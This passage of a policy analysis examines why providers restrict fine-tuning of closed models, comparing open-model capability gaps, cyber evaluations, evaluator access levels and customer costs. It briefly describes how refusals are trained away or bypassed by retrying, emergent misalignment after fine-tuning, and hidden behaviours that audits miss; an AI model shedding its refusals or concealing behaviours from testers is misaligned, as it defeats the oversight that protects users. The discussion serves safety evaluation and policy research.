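| GPT-5 | 150.0 | customers invited by Microsoft |
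| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.6 | anyone with enough hardware |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 156.3 | Google Cloud customers, in preview |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.2 | no customers, as far as is publicly known |

These scores are rough, and the uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap. Even so, they make it hard to defend some of the restrictions as protection against misuse. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-5. Microsoft had been accepting requests to join its private preview of GPT-5 fine-tuning since at least December 2025, and in June it still admitted only invited customers. GPT-4.1 scored 14 points below Kimi K2.6, so closing it to new customers can't have kept much dangerous capability from anyone, and OpenAI didn't claim that it would.

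GPT-5.5 had a bigger lead over open models, but Google was selling fine-tuning of a Gemini model that scored only 2 points lower. OpenAI's restriction therefore didn't keep near-frontier fine-tuning off the market. A malicious customer might still have preferred an open model to Gemini, because Google can inspect the training file and disable the fine-tuned model.

### The case that customers can go elsewhere

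A customer that can't fine-tune a closed model may be able to fine-tune an open one without changing cloud companies. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists Qwen 3.8 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GLM 4.7 Flash and Google's own Gemma 4 models among the models customers can tune. Customers can export the tuned weights and run them anywhere. In December 2025, Microsoft began offering Qwen3-32B and the small Ministral 3B through the same interface as OpenAI's models, according to AliciaFrame.

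Open models have also become useful for demanding work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If this is right, someone with harmful plans has little reason to apply for a restricted service, show ID and let the provider monitor their use.

The safeguards on open models are also weak. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with a model's weights can often easily reverse its training to refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers didn't need to do this when the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, because they could get past the refusal by trying again a few times.

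This objection is weaker in practice, because Epoch's four-month figure describes the best open models, while the ones Google tunes for its customers are mostly small or medium-sized. Google Cloud offers the larger GLM 5.2 only as a "teacher", whose answers are used to train a smaller model. Fine-tuning the largest open models takes more hardware and skill, though Schreiber and Goldstein did it with a 671-billion-parameter model. A well-funded group could do the same, but for a lone criminal the practical gap is probably wider than four months.

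A restriction can also make safety worse by driving legitimate customers to models that nobody supervises. If the insurer from the earlier examples fine-tuned GPT-4.1, OpenAI would screen its file, test the resulting model and block it if it failed. The insurer would have to do all of this itself if it fine-tuned Qwen and ran the exported weights on its own. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* likewise argues that no company can enforce guardrails on a model after it has been downloaded.

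Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, has argued that closed models become "much closer to open-access models in risk profile" once customers can fine-tune them. The comparison is fair about how easily a model can lose its refusals, but it leaves out the fact that a provider can screen, monitor and withdraw a tuned model, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

### Why a few months can matter

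The gap between open and closed models can be larger for the most dangerous skills than the average across many skills. AISI tested hacking separately and found that the leading open models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI says the delay gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to act before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

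Suppose a closed model can find a serious flaw in an insurer's claims website in July, and an open model can find it in November. If the insurer has access to the closed model, it has four months to find and fix the flaw. The delay does little for a company without access, which is one reason providers offer permissive variants to approved defenders.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did much worse than the best closed models in a test of cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how models performed when given 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 software. The best closed models achieved the most severe outcome, an exploit that let the attacker run any code on the target, in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

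Kimi K3 had no successes in 41 tries. Its true success rate on tasks like these could still be as high as about 7%, but that is far below the closed models' 49%. The difference was smaller on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

These are strong reasons to be careful with the most capable models, with two qualifications. The tests used Kimi K3 as Moonshot supplied it, and an attacker might narrow the gap by training it further. The protection also lasts only until open models catch up, so a provider that restricted fine-tuning to prevent misuse should relax the restriction as they do. In mid-2026, OpenAI still didn't offer fine-tuning for o3, even though o3 scored 4 points below Kimi K2.6.

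### Does the harm need changed weights?

Attackers often don't need fine-tuning to get dangerous capabilities from a closed model. UK AISI and CAISI tested American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, and don't mention fine-tuning them. The ability to write severe exploits was already in the weights. For an attacker who wants that ability, getting past the provider's filters matters more than training the model.

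Fine-tuning can still add to the danger by removing refusals or teaching new skills. For example, Google's first cyber variant found more flaws in V8 than the standard model it came from. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data gives a more reliable estimate of the most a model could do. AISI says that opening a fine-tuning service should prompt new tests of a model already in use, because customers might draw out abilities that earlier tests missed.

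The case for restricting fine-tuning is therefore stronger for skills that depend on specialised training data than for questions the model can already answer. Even for those skills, the provider can keep applying its filters to a tuned model, so a customer who trained away the refusals would still have to get past the filters unless the provider had relaxed them for that customer.

### Does selection keep out the right customers?

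Many of the access rules have little to do with safety. At different times, OpenAI selected customers by past use or spending. Either condition could admit a criminal and exclude a careful hospital that had never fine-tuned a model.

The identity check for o4-mini is better targeted, because OpenAI can more easily trace and ban someone who has shown ID. The cyber programmes go much further by checking an applicant's security, staff and authority to run tests. No provider appears to have published how many harmful applicants its checks have stopped, so the effect of these checks is unknown.

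None of these checks does much about careless customers. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 applicants are malicious and 200 are careless. An identity check that deterred four of the five malicious applicants would still admit all 200 careless ones. The experiments on harmless data suggest that even a well-meaning and reasonably careful customer can weaken a model's refusals.

### Accidents in ordinary products

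The harm from accidental safety loss depends on how many people use a product, so it hardly matters that open models lag behind the frontier. If the insurer's tuned assistant had 100,000 conversations a month and gave dangerous advice in one of every 1,000, it would do so 100 times a month. A model four months behind the frontier could cause just as much harm.

Withholding fine-tuning would prevent this only if the insurer then used a standard model. Testing each tuned model deals with the problem more directly and lets the insurer keep its product, provided the tests cover the right behaviour.

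OpenAI weakened its testing commitments in one respect in April 2025, the month it opened GPT-4.1 to fine-tuning. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticised its updated Preparedness Framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was otherwise happy to see the framework updated. OpenAI still tests customers' models for problems such as hate and illicit advice, but these tests don't replace an assessment of a tuned model's most dangerous capabilities.

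### What researchers lose

Outsiders learned much of what they know about safety loss in closed models by using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Qi's team used the ordinary service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Schreiber and Goldstein could check the insecure-code result because GPT-4o was still available for fine-tuning. Once OpenAI stops accepting new training jobs in January 2027, nobody will be able to repeat these experiments through its self-serve service.

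Newer models are a bigger problem for outside researchers. Only OpenAI and anyone it privately gives access can test whether harmless training data weakens GPT-5.5's refusals, as it did GPT-3.5 Turbo's. OpenAI's researchers have published valuable work on the subject, including the discovery of the toxic-persona feature, but outsiders can't check such results on models they aren't allowed to train.

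OpenAI isn't responsible for every gap in the evidence, because Google sells fine-tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash and researchers could use it to test whether Gemini behaves like GPT-4o. They can also use open models, but results from small ones may be a poor guide to the largest closed models, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment grew with model size.

Limited access to models was already a concern when OpenAI was expanding its fine-tuning service. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published studies and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. Researchers had dropped some projects, including some on behaviour seen only in the most capable models, because they couldn't get enough access to suitable models. Simple prompting was enough for many tests of what models could do, but research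 on alignment and robustness sometimes needed fine-tuning.

### Access for researchers only

Bucknall and Trager proposed a separate "research API" that would let trusted researchers do more than ordinary customers while the weights stayed on the provider's servers. The provider would offer at least supervised fine-tuning and explain how the training worked. It would also keep old versions available after releasing newer models, which would have protected the GPT-4o experiments. This is a form of structured access, in which the provider controls what each user can do with a model.

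*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need to do more than send prompts and read answers. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts people might send, and a model may have a hidden behaviour that none of the tested prompts triggers. Fine-tuning can bring out some of these behaviours.

Charnock and colleagues turned this argument into three levels of access for outside evaluators:

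| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model |
|---|---|
| 1, black-box | send prompts, read the reasoning, switch filters off, use versions without safety training |
| 2, grey-box | also fine-tune on its own data without filtering, and see the probabilities of output tokens |
| 3, white-box | also examine and change internal activity, and fine-tune with its own training objective |

They say the middle level is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. They acknowledge that an evaluator's training files could help attackers if leaked, and that a dishonest evaluator could misuse the model. They recommend keeping the weights on the developer's servers, using temporary accounts, and signing non-disclosure agreements. These measures seem reasonable for a few known organisations, which are much easier to supervise than thousands of customers.

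Their evidence that companies already offer such fine-tuning is weaker. It appears to rest on supervised fine-tuning that OpenAI offered in 2023, and OpenAI's public service screened training files. Unfiltered fine-tuning of a new frontier model would be a larger step.

The first level's versions without safety training are only a partial substitute. They can show what a model would do if all its refusals disappeared, but not how many disappear when an insurer trains the model on 2,000 claims, which a customer's safety team would need to know.

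Newer proposals mostly concern how to make deeper access routine. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends shared access levels and common security rules, including giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* goes further and argues that outside safety researchers should have the same access to models as the companies' staff.

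Companies also have to decide who gets access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) warns that developers control their own access programmes and can favour research that suits their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. For example, a company might prefer not to support a study showing that its new model stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data.

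Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify whether this includes fine-tuning. A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access to any model that users can fine-tune, according to Charnock and colleagues. So when OpenAI stops customers from fine-tuning a model, this recommendation no longer applies to it.

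### Has any evaluator had fine-tuning access?

Outside researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 in 2023, when it was still close to the frontier. There appears to be no public confirmation that an outside evaluator or government institute has had fine-tuning access to the most capable closed models of 2025 and 2026.

The best-documented recent arrangement is a pilot by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to a wide range of private information. The report's summary of what the companies provided doesn't mention fine-tuning.

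Government institutes have had unusual access too. AISI says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues report that the companies let AISI and CAISI examine several versions of their safety filters. Neither account mentions fine-tuning, but that doesn't prove it never happened, since the British government keeps some of these arrangements private. In January 2026, a minister told Parliament that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models AISI can test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

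Even basic access depends on the companies' goodwill. METR let any company withdraw from its pilot without public notice until that company had approved the release of its private information. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). A government spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

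### What customers lose

The best evidence that the restrictions hurt customers concerns speed. AliciaFrame reports that Docusign, which sells electronic-signature software, used fine-tuned models to halve its processing time and cut its cost per document by more than 50%. Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, says its small tuned models did better at its tasks than larger, leading models and ran much faster.

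Discovery Bank says responses that used to take five or six seconds now take one and a half to two. It calls this a 50% reduction, though by its own figures the reduction is about two-thirds. The bank also combined three steps into one, so fine-tuning may not account for all of the improvement. Microsoft published all these results to promote its fine-tuning service, and none includes a comparison with the best current prompt on a small standard model.

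The main evidence on fine-tuning for languages is still SK Telecom's Korean-language project with GPT-4. Newer models may have closed some of the gap without fine-tuning, but customers can't measure what they are missing because they have no tuned GPT-5.5 for comparison.

Evidence on whether fine-tuning makes style more consistent comes mostly from customers' accounts, such as one from a customer who needed a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to keep a character's personality steady. OpenAI used to agree, telling businesses in a 2025 report quoted by Tessl that fine-tuned models better understood their industry's terminology, style and context.

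Many of these customers could switch to an open model. CoStar, a property company, chose the open model Ministral 3B for home searches because it was small, fast, cheap and, once fine-tuned, accurate enough. Open models therefore weaken the case for restrictions, but also make them less of a burden on customers. Restrictions hurt customers most when no open model is good enough for their task, which is also when restrictions are most likely to keep a dangerous ability out of reach.

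The insurer could switch to Qwen 3.8 27B, training it on Google's cloud and keeping the weights so that no provider could retire its model. But it would have to run its own tests and pay for a machine to host the model. Even at $1 an hour, a machine running all month would cost about $730, compared with the $39 the insurer would have paid to use a fine-tuned GPT-4o. A large company with steady traffic could easily afford that. For a small one, the biggest harm from the restrictions may be losing a service that charged only for the tokens it used.
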